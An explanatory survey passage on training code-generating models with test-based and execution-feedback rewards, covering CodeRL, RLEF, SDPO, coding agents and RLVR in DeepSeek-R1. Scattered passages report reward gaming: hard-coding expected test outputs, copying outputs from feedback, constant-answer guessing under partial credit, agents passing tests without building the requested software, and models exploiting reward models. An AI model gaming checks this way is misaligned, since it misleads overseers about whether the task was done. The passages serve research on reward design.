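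It is doubtful that the critic's token-level scores are reliable. The critic learned to predict one outcome from a summary of the whole program, but CodeRL uses it to score single tokens, which it was not trained to do. Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, found that token-level scores from a similar critic often made training worse. They used their own critic only to estimate a baseline for the whole program.

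### How much the reward helped

Le and colleagues started from CodeT5, a code model with 770 million parameters, and first trained it to imitate the correct solutions. They then continued training it, weighting imitation and the test reward equally. The figures below are the share of the 5,000 APPS test problems that each version solved with one program.

| Training after the first round of imitation | Solved |
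|---|---|
| None | 2.00% |
| More imitation | 1.50% |
| Test reward only | 1.64% |
| Imitation and reward, no critic | 1.62% |
| Imitation and reward, no baseline | 1.36% |
| Imitation and reward, with critic and baseline | 2.20% |

The full method solved about ten more problems than the starting model, a difference small enough to be chance. Training on test results without the critic made the model worse. A simple rule that gave later tokens less weight did no better, at 1.64%. So the critic seems to have helped here, despite the mismatch in how it was trained. GPT-Neo, an older open model with 2.7 billion parameters, improved more, from 1.12% to 1.44%.

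### Example tests while the model is writing

CodeRL's better-known results also depend on a procedure that uses the example tests after training:

1. The model writes a batch of programs, typically 200, and the system runs them on the example tests.
2. If some pass, a second critic estimates at each token how likely the program so far is to succeed. The system cuts each passing program at its most promising point, and the model writes a new ending.
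3. If none pass, the critic picks the most promising failure. A separate repair model rewrites it, given the type of error, and the system returns to step 2 with any repairs that pass.

Programs that pass the example tests still go through step 2 because the hidden tests are more thorough. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of the factorials of two numbers. The model's first program calculated both factorials, which was correct but too slow for large inputs. The rewritten version calculated only the factorial of the smaller number, which is the answer, and passed every hidden test.

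With 1,000 programs per problem, refining and repairing raised the share of problems with at least one correct program from 17.8% to 21.0%. When the system had to submit one of the 1,000, chosen with the example tests, it solved 7.7% of problems without this procedure and 8.5% with it. Both figures are more than three times the 2.2% solved when only a single program was generated. Using test results to choose among programs raised the share of problems solved far more than using them to train the model.

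The headline figure for a single program, 2.69%, includes refining and repairing, so it isn't the success rate of one attempt. Gorinski and colleagues concluded that most of CodeRL's improvement seemed to come from this extra generation, not from reinforcement learning. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found further evidence in *RLTF* when they ran the released CodeRL model without refining or repairing and measured 1.30%, using random sampling instead of the more careful search behind the 2.20%. A CodeT5 model they had trained only by imitation also scored 1.30%.

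Le and colleagues also tested the APPS-trained model on MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems, without training it on that set. With 80 attempts per problem, CodeRL solved 63.0%, compared with 60.2% for the version trained by imitation alone and 61.4% for a much larger GPT model, with 137 billion parameters, that had been trained on MBPP. MBPP prompts include the three tests for each problem, so a model can hard-code the expected answers, though Le and colleagues expected this to happen only very occasionally.

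### Making the reward less sparse

PPOCoder, from Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds two comparisons with a correct solution to CodeRL's four rewards. One is the share of the solution's syntax subtrees, such as a condition or a function call, that also occur in the model's program. The other is the share of its data flows, meaning the links from each variable to the variables that supply its value. The total is

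$$R=r_{\text{tests}}+r_{\text{syntax}}+r_{\text{flow}}-\beta\,\text{KL}$$

This gives the model information even when every sample fails, but it again rewards overlap with a reference solution. The program that prints the shorter word fails its tests, which scores −0.3. However, its data flows match the solution completely and perhaps 80% of its subtrees do, so it earns −0.3 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.5 before the KL penalty. A correct program with an unusual design that matches 20% of the subtrees and 10% of the flows earns 1.3.

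Shojaee and colleagues report that PPOCoder solved 1.74% of APPS problems with one program per problem, compared with 1.71% for CodeRL. On MBPP, it reached 68.2% with 80 attempts. They credit part of the improvement on MBPP to replacing the imitation loss with a KL penalty, which made the model less likely to memorise APPS solutions. They tested the separate parts of the reward only on Java-to-Python translation and measured only compile rate, so their experiments don't show whether rewarding structural matches leads to more correct programs.

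Liu and colleagues kept CodeRL's rewards and used Python's error messages to add a penalty at the faulty line. If a 200-token program crashes on a ten-token line, each of those ten tokens gets a penalty of −0.3 × 200/10 = −6. The line's total penalty is therefore −60, the same as if all 200 tokens had each received −0.3. If the program times out or recurses endlessly, the penalty applies to all the code, because no single line is responsible. Indentation errors get no added penalty because their cause is too hard to locate. Liu and colleagues also had the model write new programs throughout training, whereas CodeRL learned from a fixed collection.

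A model trained only by imitation solved 1.30% of APPS problems with one attempt per problem. Adding the four rewards raised this to 1.37%, and adding the line penalties raised it to 1.41%, a further gain of about two problems in 5,000. The effect of the line penalties was clearer with 1,000 attempts per problem, where they raised the share solved from 18.3% to 19.3%.

In *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the model starts with most of a correct solution and only has to finish it. Suppose a program has three conditional statements, and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It will get all three right in only 2.7% of attempts, but if it starts with the first two already written, it will succeed 30% of the time. Once the model succeeds often enough, the starting point moves back to an earlier conditional, and this repeats until the model has to write the whole program.

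StepCoder also updates the model only on code that the tests ran. If every test input takes the first branch of an `if` statement, the second branch can't have affected the result, but ordinary training still rewards or penalizes it. Over many samples these rewards and penalties mostly cancel out, so the benefit of removing them is less noise.

Dou and colleagues found many faults in APPS, including missing outputs and reference solutions that didn't run. They corrected or removed the faulty problems, which left 7,456. They then compared the methods using the same starting model, DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct with 6.7 billion parameters. The figures are the percentage of problems solved with one program. HumanEval is a set of 164 handwritten problems, and none of the models was trained on HumanEval or MBPP for this comparison.

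| Training | Cleaned APPS | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.2 | 64.2 | 78.0 |
| Imitating solutions | 29.8 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| PPO on test results | 31.7 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| PPOCoder | 32.1 | 63.8 | 76.8 |
| RLTF | 32.7 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| StepCoder | 36.1 | 67.0 | 78.7 |

Only StepCoder is clearly ahead of plain PPO on the cleaned APPS problems. PPOCoder's lead of 0.4 points is about seven problems. StepCoder reached 35.5% with only its curriculum and 34.6% with only its masking, so each helped, though their gains overlap. Imitation lowered the model's HumanEval score by 22.5 points, whereas reinforcement learning on the same problems lowered it little or not at all. For a model that already writes good code, this is a stronger argument for test rewards than CodeRL's own results.

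### Rewards for each line

The most detailed signal scores every line as the model writes it. Having people label each line as right or wrong would be expensive. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, produced the labels automatically. A language model rewrote one line of a correct program, sometimes changing what the line did and sometimes only how it did it. The new line counted as good if the altered program still passed its tests and bad if it failed. A second network learned to predict these labels and then supplied a reward at the end of each line.

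The method needs thorough tests, because a harmful change that no test detects gets a "good" label. Ye and colleagues found such cases in MBPP and had a language model write more tests. The trained network then recognised 84% of the good lines but only 65% of the bad ones, so about a third of the bad lines would still get a good score.

They applied line rewards to CodeT5+, a newer version of CodeT5, and tested the result on 100 MBPP problems.

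| Training | Solved, one attempt | Solved, 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.0% | 60.3% |
| CodeRL | 18.1% | 61.0% |
| PPOCoder | 18.5% | 61.9% |
| Learned reward for the whole program | 20.1% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward for each line | 18.7% | 63.8% |

The table doesn't support Ye and colleagues' claim that line rewards are significantly better than whole-program rewards. With 80 attempts, line rewards solved only about two more problems than PPOCoder, and with one attempt a whole-program reward did better. The most encouraging result is for problems with long solutions, where the share solved in 80 attempts rose from 50.0% to 59.6%, though these problems are only part of a small test set.

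### Passing every test or a share of them

CodeRL gives the same reward, −0.3, to a program that fails one test and a program that fails all of them. RLTF adds a term that rises with the share of tests passed, $-0.3+1.3\times\text{share}$. Gorinski and colleagues use the square root of the share, so the first test passed adds the most reward. The table compares the rewards on a problem with ten tests, with the square-root reward rescaled to a maximum of 1.

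| Tests passed | All or nothing | CodeRL | RLTF's added term | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.17 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rewarding the share of tests passed is useful when passing some tests reflects progress toward a solution. The slow factorial program passes the tests with small inputs and is closer to correct than a program that fails every test, but an all-or-nothing reward gives both the same score.

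On other problems, rewarding the share of tests passed encourages guessing. Suppose the answer is always "yes" or "no", and "no" is right in six of ten tests. The model writes eight programs. Seven attempt the problem but contain a bug and pass four tests each, and the eighth always prints "no" and passes six. The mean reward is 0.425. The guess scores 0.175 above the mean and becomes more likely, while the seven real attempts score below it and become less likely. With an all-or-nothing reward, all eight programs score zero, so none becomes more or less likely.

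The experiments don't settle whether rewarding the share of tests passed is better. In the RLTF study, adding the share raised the success rate from 1.41% to 1.45% with one attempt and from 19.3% to 19.9% with 1,000. Gorinski and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on MBPP that solved 25.5% of problems with one program, against 24.2% with CodeRL's method and 22.1% with PPO. However, they also reused stored correct programs in training. In runs without a KL penalty, removing the stored programs lowered the success rate with 100 attempts from 56.1% to 45.0%. A reasonable choice is to use the share while correct programs are rare and drop it on problems where a constant answer passes many tests.

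### Test rewards in 2026

All-or-nothing rewards and rewards based on the share of tests passed are both still in use. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes all-or-nothing as the standard reward for code. *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of tests passed, on a collection of problems that still includes APPS, and trains with GRPO without a KL penalty or a critic that scores tokens. Other recent systems let the model read the test output and try again over several turns.

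ExecVerify obtains a denser reward by first training the model on a different task, predicting what existing code does. The Python interpreter runs a short program and records every step. The model then predicts the output and answers up to ten questions about the run, such as which statement comes next or what value a variable holds. The output and the questions each count for half of a maximum reward of 2. A model that predicts the output correctly and answers seven of ten questions correctly gets 2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 1.7. With the same seven correct answers but the wrong output, it gets 0.7. Unlike CodeRL's critic, the interpreter doesn't have to estimate which steps are right.

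The model then learns from test results how to write code. Each score below is the average of nine measures from four groups of coding benchmarks, for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.0 |
| Test rewards only | 53.9 |
| Imitation and output prediction, then test rewards | 54.9 |
| Imitation, output and step prediction, then test rewards | 57.1 |

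The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because both models went through the same stages. Rewarding the intermediate steps added 2.2 points. The final model came close to a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored 59.0.

All of these methods need tests, and most code comes without them. Gorinski and colleagues took 100,000 Java functions from GitHub, used a tool called EvoSuite to generate tests for them, and converted the tests to Python. After removing unusable cases and problems that their model never solved, they had 2,229 problems left. Adding these to the MBPP training problems raised the share of HumanEval problems solved within 100 attempts from 40.2% to 45.9%. Tests made this way check whether new code behaves like the original function, so any bug in the original becomes part of the expected answer.

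Xu and colleagues trained their model without any expected answers. The model reads a problem and writes inputs for it, but not the correct outputs. It then writes several programs. The system runs them all on those inputs and scores each program by the share of inputs on which it gives the most common output.

Scoring programs by how often they agree with the majority can favor faulty ones. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and three of four programs start from zero and look for anything larger. On the list 3, 7, 2, all four return 7. On the list −5, −2, the three faulty programs return 0 and the correct one returns −2. The faulty programs score 1.0 because they match the majority on both lists, and the correct one scores 0.5 because it matches on only one.

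Xu and colleagues checked programs against hidden tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Among programs that fully agreed with the majority, 44.2% were wrong for a 4-billion-parameter model and 51.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Among programs with a score of 0.5 or less, more than 91% were wrong. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a program is right, although disagreement is good evidence that it is wrong.

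Their method, ERPO, therefore ignores the top-scoring half of each group and trains mainly by making the lowest-scoring programs less likely. It also limits how random the model's output can become, because repeated penalties spread probability over increasingly strange programs. Training would still make the correct program in the list example less likely, but such cases are a small minority of the low-scoring programs.

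The figures below are for the 4-billion-parameter model, which trained on the LiveCodeBench problem statements without their hidden tests.

| Training | Solved, one attempt | Solved, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| GRPO on agreement | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| GRPO on the public example tests | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| ERPO on agreement | 36.7% | 46.3% |

Training with ordinary GRPO on the agreement score made the model's programs more alike, so extra attempts helped less. ERPO improved both figures, and on three other sets of contest problems it raised the average for one attempt from 13.8% to 25.4%. It also outperformed training on real example tests, but that run used ordinary GRPO. Because the two runs differed in both update rule and signal, the comparison doesn't show that agreement is a better training signal than tests with known answers.

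## Test output as text the model reads in RLEF

Suppose a program should print the longer of two words, but prints "cat" when given "cat" and "horse". CodeRL gave such a result a reward of −0.3, the same as any other wrong answer. A text message can instead include the input ("cat horse"), the expected output ("horse") and the actual output ("cat"). A model that reads this message alongside its own code can work out that the comparison is reversed.

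Some messages narrow down the fault more than others. An example crash message in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the error (division by zero), the line (73) and the last input. After a wrong answer, a message usually gives the input and the expected and actual outputs but no line, and after a timeout it gives only the input. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) distinguishes these messages, which are available after a run, from records of the program's intermediate states during the run. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes FLARE, a system in which a small extra model marks suspicious lines, because a failed test is often too coarse to show where the fault is.

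### Prompting a model to debug its own code

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether existing models could use such messages without further training. The prompt included a few worked examples of debugging, and the model could revise a failed program up to ten times. Most successful repairs took no more than three rounds. One task was to translate 560 functions from C++ to Python, with ten unit tests for each. The table shows the percentage of translations that passed.

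| Model | First attempt | Verdict only | Test message | Message plus the model's explanation of its code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 80.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 90.4 |

GPT-4 gained 3.6 points from being told that its program was wrong and another 7.9 from reading the test's message. Codex, an older OpenAI model for code, got most of its gain from being told that its program was wrong. When the models judged their translations without running the tests, GPT-4 reached only 78.2% and GPT-3.5 didn't improve.

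These gains overstate how well the models used the feedback. As in Mündler and colleagues' test of their type checker, only failed solutions got another attempt, so the score could not fall. The extra attempts alone would have raised it somewhat, even if the models had not used the message.

The same caution applies to the mathematics results of Madaan and colleagues. Their models gained almost nothing from self-criticism unless an outside source identified the wrong answers. With that help, the models revised only wrong answers, and the gains in the results table were 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, 1.4 for ChatGPT and 0.7 for GPT-4. The paper's text gives a larger gain of over five points. Part of the improvement may have come simply from a second try.

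*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model write up to six of its own tests per problem. After a failure, the model wrote a short reflection on what went wrong, which stayed in the prompt for the next attempt. The method raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80% to 91%, but lowered its score on MBPP from 80.1% to 77.1%.

The difference comes from faulty tests, which the model wrote itself. About 1% of the programs that passed these tests on HumanEval were wrong, compared with 16% on MBPP. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed the tests were correct, so in those cases the model received a message to repair working code.

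Shinn and colleagues also measured the effects of tests and reflections separately on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% with neither, 60% with tests alone, 52% with reflections alone, and 68% with both. The changes from 60% are only four problems each, but they suggest that reflection without tests can do harm, because the model keeps editing programs that were already right. A much weaker model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

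### Repairing a program or starting again

Repair uses computation that could have gone into a fresh attempt. If a fresh attempt at some problem succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 51% of the time. Repairing a failed first attempt is worthwhile only if the repair succeeds more than 30% of the time.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones, keeping the total number of programs equal. On 300 APPS problems, GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many problems by writing ten programs and repairing each failure once as it did with 20 fresh attempts. When it wrote only two programs and tried ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh attempts. GPT-3.5 mostly did no better with repair than without it. Starting with more programs helped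 more than adding repairs, probably because a larger set was more likely to include a program that was nearly right.

In their system, the model had to explain the error before fixing it, and poor explanations limited its repairs. They asked 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, then had GPT-4 attempt repairs from those explanations and from its own. Its repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the programmers'. On the hardest problems, the figures were 3.7% and 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers, and it never expressed doubt. The test output was available in both conditions, so GPT-4's difficulty was in interpreting it.

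### How RLEF trains a model to use messages

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, set out to train this ability. RLEF stands for reinforcement learning with execution feedback. The researchers, at Meta, presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They used CodeContests, a collection of problems from programming competitions, and two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training works as follows:

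1. The model reads a problem and writes a program.
2. The system runs the program on the public tests, which the problem statement includes. If any fail, it adds a message to the conversation with each failed input and either the expected and actual outputs, the error trace, or a note that the program ran out of time or memory.
3. The model reads the whole conversation and writes another program, up to a limit of three attempts.
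4. When a program passes the public tests or the attempts run out, the system runs the last program on the hidden tests as well. The result sets the reward.

The hidden tests are necessary because the messages contain expected outputs, which a model could copy into its next program. Copying would be easy because CodeContests problems in the validation and test sets have one to seven public tests, with a median of one.

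With $a_t$ for the reply at attempt $t$ and $c_t$ for the conversation before it, the reward is

$$R_t=r_t-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid c_t)}{\rho(a_t\mid c_t)},\qquad r_t=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{final program passes every test}\\ -1 & \text{final program fails any test}\\ -0.2 & \text{reply contains no valid code}\end{cases}$$

A valid program that fails before the last attempt gets a reward of 0. Gehring and colleagues added the −0.2 penalty for invalid code because early versions of the model sometimes wrote such code before the final reply.

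The second term of $R_t$ is the KL penalty, with $\beta=0.05$. RLEF computes it from the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of their product. Suppose a reply has 400 tokens, and each is 1% more likely under the trained model than under the original. The penalty would be about 0.2 with the product and 0.0005 with the mean. Doubling the reply's length would double the penalty with the product but not with the mean, so using the product would favour short replies.

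RLEF updates the model using PPO, with one advantage for each reply. The advantage is the sum of the rewards from that reply onward minus a second network's prediction of that sum. Suppose a conversation fails twice and then succeeds, and the network predicted −0.5, −0.6 and −0.2 before the three replies. Ignoring the KL penalty, the rewards from each reply onward sum to 1, so the advantages are 1.5, 1.6 and 1.2. Because all three are positive, the update makes the two wrong programs more likely along with the right one. Over many conversations, an early program becomes more likely if conversations that begin with it tend to end in success.

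The smaller model solved 13.7% of test problems when training predicted a separate value for every token, compared with 16.0% when it did not. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took 2,304 GPUs about 20 hours.

### A repair in three attempts

One problem in the paper gives two whole numbers, $l$ and $r$, and asks for the largest remainder when dividing $a$ by $b$, where $l \le b \le a \le r$. The public test contains four pairs of values for $l$ and $r$.

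The trained 70-billion-parameter model first wrote a program that usually printed half of $r$, rounded down. For 8 and 26, the program printed 13, but the correct answer is 12, the remainder when dividing 26 by 14. The message listed the expected outputs (0, 1, 12 and 499999999) next to the actual ones (0, 1, 13 and 499999999).

The model then replaced the formula with a loop that divides $r$ by every number from $l$ to $r$ and keeps the largest remainder. The loop is correct, but it would take about two minutes on the last pair, 1 and 999999999. The next message was that execution took too long.

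The third program again uses a formula. It divides $r$ by $l$ or by the smallest integer above $r/2$, whichever is larger, and prints the remainder. It passed the public and hidden tests.

CodeRL would have given the first program a reward of −0.3 and the second −0.6, although the second used the right method. The messages showed that the first program had a small error in one answer and that the second was too slow, and each rewrite addressed the problem described in its message.

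### What the training improved

The test set has 165 problems. The figures below are the percentage solved, before and after training.

| Procedure | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent attempts, one submission | 11.8 | 9.7 | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| Up to three attempts with messages, one submission | 10.5 | 16.0 | 27.5 | 40.1 |
| 100 attempts with messages, ten submissions | 24.8 | 28.7 | 50.3 | 54.5 |

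Before training, the larger model scored about one point higher when it read test output than when it made independent attempts, while the smaller model scored slightly lower, much as Olausson and colleagues would have predicted. After training, both models did clearly better with test output. AlphaCodium, an earlier system that prompted GPT-4 through many stages of writing, testing and repair, had solved 29% of problems with five submissions from 100 samples.

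The gain shrinks when the model has many attempts. With three attempts, the larger model solved 46% more problems than before training, but with 100 it solved only 8% more. Much of the gain therefore came from problems the original model could also have solved, but with more attempts. Gehring and colleagues also suspect that reinforcement learning made the outputs less varied, which would make extra attempts less useful.

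The smaller model's fall from 11.8% to 9.7% with independent attempts suggests a drawback of rewarding only the end of a conversation. A success on the third attempt gets the same reward as one on the first, so the reward does little to favor a correct first program. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, warns of this effect and gives most of the weight to the first attempt.

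However, RLEF's results are weak evidence for the effect. The fall is between three and four problems, and reinforcement learning on single attempts lowered the smaller model's score by a similar amount. On the 117 validation problems, which the researchers also used to choose the final version of the model, its score with independent attempts rose from 9.4% to 16.2%.

Gehring and colleagues compared several ways of training. All the scores below are for up to three attempts. The prompt included the messages during testing in every row except the fourth, where they were absent from both training and testing.

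| Training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 27.5 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 10.0 | 27.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 10.9 | 32.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on three attempts without messages | 10.9 | not run |
| RLEF | 16.0 | 40.1 |

Imitating 313,639 successful conversations didn't help. For the larger model, reinforcement learning on single attempts accounts for 5.4 of the 12.6 points, which leaves 7.2 for practice with messages. The fourth row is a less clean comparison because the model always had to write three programs, even if an earlier one had passed the public tests, and so could replace a correct program with a wrong one. A separate repair model in the style of CodeRL also fell short, scoring 12.6% at the smaller size.

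More detailed test output helped only the larger model. When the system ran each attempt on 20 tests and reported up to eight failures, the 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 38.0% to 41.2%, while the smaller model's fell from 16.0% to 14.4%. The paper gives 38.0% as the starting point here but 40.1% in its main results. RLEF also improved the larger model's score on easier problems outside the competition set. With test messages, its score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, rose from 75.0% to 80.4%.

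### Messages from unrelated programs

A trained model might respond to any failure message by writing a different program, without using the message's contents. To test this, Gehring and colleagues replaced each message with one from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The conversation still ended as soon as a program passed the real public tests, so the model still received a correct pass-or-fail signal and lost only the details relevant to its own program.

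With these random messages, both trained models repaired far fewer errors. A single conversation was less likely to end with a correct program, and the gap widened as the researchers allowed more attempts. But the chance that at least one of ten conversations succeeded fell only slightly.

The control shows that the trained models use the contents of the messages, and that the contents matter most when there is only one conversation. It also shows that some of the benefit comes from trying more varied programs. Before training, the models often repeated the same program even though the message described the error. After training, they made larger changes, and over ten conversations those changes often led to a solution even when the messages were irrelevant.

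The control can't show exactly how much a correct message helps, because an unrelated one may mislead the model. Part of the drop could come from attempts to fix errors that the program never had. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) used a more careful design on small models without further training. The repair prompts contained the failed code, facts from running it, both, or neither. Placebo prompts had the same template and number of bullet points as the real feedback. The benefit came from counterexamples (inputs for which the program's output was wrong), not from seeing the failed code again.

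### Learning from messages that won't be there later

RLEF's models still need test output when someone uses them. Hübotter and colleagues' method, SDPO, instead uses feedback messages to improve the model's first attempt. The model writes a program, and SDPO calculates the probability of each token twice, once with the original prompt and once with feedback added. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first.

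In SDPO's example, the model is asked to list all numbers from 1 to $n$ and writes `range(1, n + 1)`. It then receives feedback not to include $n$. If the probability of `+ 1` is 0.8 without the feedback and 0.1 with it, the advantage is log(0.1/0.8) ≈ −2.1, while the advantages of the correct tokens around it stay near zero. One sentence of feedback thus gives each token a separate signal. CodeRL's critic had a similar purpose, but SDPO needs no extra network.

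On LiveCodeBench, SDPO brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many samples. Error messages account for only part of the gain. If any attempt in a group solves the problem, SDPO adds that solution to the prompt and leaves out the error message, so the messages matter only on problems where every attempt fails, and GRPO learns nothing from those problems. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method that trains the model to produce its corrected second answer on the first try.

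*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) has the model predict what its program will print, instead of running it, and use that prediction as feedback for a revision. A wrong prediction can hide a bug or indicate one that doesn't exist, so the researchers supply real outputs at the start of training.

### Agents on longer tasks

RLEF's conversations cover at most three versions of one short program. Coding agents work in whole repositories, where they read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. Training them requires many projects with working tests. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), developers obtain these by using real GitHub issues, as in SWE-Gym, or by inserting bugs into working software, as in SWE-smith, which has produced tens of thousands of tasks.

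*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an agent in two stages, first fine-tuning it on selected attempts to teach it to use the tools correctly, then running more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. The agent solved 39.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests. Three other agents, each with 32 billion parameters and trained with help from a stronger model, had improved from 14.3% to 40.2%, from 6.4% to 38.0% and from 7.0% to 20.6%.

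Feedback takes more time and computation on longer tasks. *COBALT* (2026) trains on recorded conversations and treats each revision as a separate decision, which avoids generating new conversations after every update. *LEAP* (2026) trains models to write code for graphics processors. Compiling and running each attempt is slow, so it reserves repeated attempts for harder problems.

*ExecCritic* (2026) applies a design similar to RLEF's to repository changes. The agent writes a patch and can revise it up to five times, with up to 40 steps per revision. It reads the output of one selected test but can't see the test's code. The full official test suite grades the last patch. A patch that fails the selected test gets a reward of 0.1, and one that changes tests in ways the rules forbid gets nothing. The reward is higher for succeeding without revision than after it, so the agent still has an incentive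 to get the first patch right.

The strongest models also benefit from tests they can run. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 a series of requests to change existing software, with or without the tests for earlier requests in the repository. Including the tests raised success by 4 to 5 percentage points. These tests count towards the grade, but they check that old features still work, so they don't reveal how to build the new one. *Building to the Test* (2026) found that agents can pass tests that cover the request itself without delivering the software the user asked for, so access to such tests carries a risk.

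## Rule-based checks of answers and instructions in DeepSeek-R1 and Tülu 3

A program can also check many answers that aren't code. A maths problem may have a single known answer, and checking an instruction to write fewer than 100 words takes only a word count. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open chat model by Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such checks. CodeRL's earlier training on test results also fits the description. RLVR became widely known two months later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train models that reason at length before answering.

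### The rewards of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's researchers started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had learned to predict text but not to answer questions. Developers usually teach such a model to imitate human-written answers first. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, skipped that stage because they suspected that human examples would limit the kinds of reasoning the model could find. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned from two rewards with equal weight:

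- **Accuracy.** In maths, the model writes its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the known answer. In competition programming, the system runs the code on tests.
- **Format.** The model has to put its reasoning between a pair of tags, separate from the answer.

A rule-based check can reject a correct answer if the program doesn't treat equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as equal. The rule also ignores everything before the final answer, so faulty reasoning that arrives at the right number earns full reward. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness because it verifies every step.

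Guo and colleagues chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks. They had seen language models exploit reward models during large-scale training, and retraining the reward model in response would have taken more computation and complicated the process.

### How GRPO compares replies

R1-Zero trained with GRPO, which scores each reply against other replies to the same prompt. For a group of replies with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of reply $i$ is

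$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. DeepSeek used groups of 16. The table below uses a group of four and assumes that accuracy and format are worth 1 each.

| Reply | Correct | Uses the tags | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
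| C | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| D | no | no | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Reply B is correct, but training does not make it more likely, because its reward equals the group mean. Once the model always uses the tags, the format reward adds 1 to every reply and no longer affects the advantages. For example, rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 1 give advantages of +1.73 for the correct reply and −0.58 for the others, the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

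The model learns nothing from a group of replies that all earn the same reward, which can happen with very easy questions as well as very hard ones. In a group of 16, all the replies earn the same reward 85% of the time when the success rate is 1% or 99%, but only 19% of the time when it is 10%.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. A single correct reply among 16 has an advantage of +3.87, while each correct reply in a group where half are correct has +1.

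GRPO also uses clipping, a limit taken from PPO. Training splits a large batch of replies into several updates, so the model drifts away from the version that generated them. Once a probability has changed by more than a set fraction, clipping removes the incentive to move it further in that direction. Tülu 3 set the fraction at 0.2. For one stage of its later model, DeepSeek set it at 10, which hardly restricts anything, because lower values kept too many tokens from contributing to learning. DeepSeek also used a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. It replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited the speed of the model's drift more than the total distance.

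### What R1-Zero gained

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both the 77.9% and 86.7% scores are well above the average for human competitors. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

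The replies also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" itself was almost absent until the middle of training. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model discovering how to reflect on its work. The word counts suggest that the model's style changed, but they can't show how much reflection contributed to accuracy. Accuracy and reply length also jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

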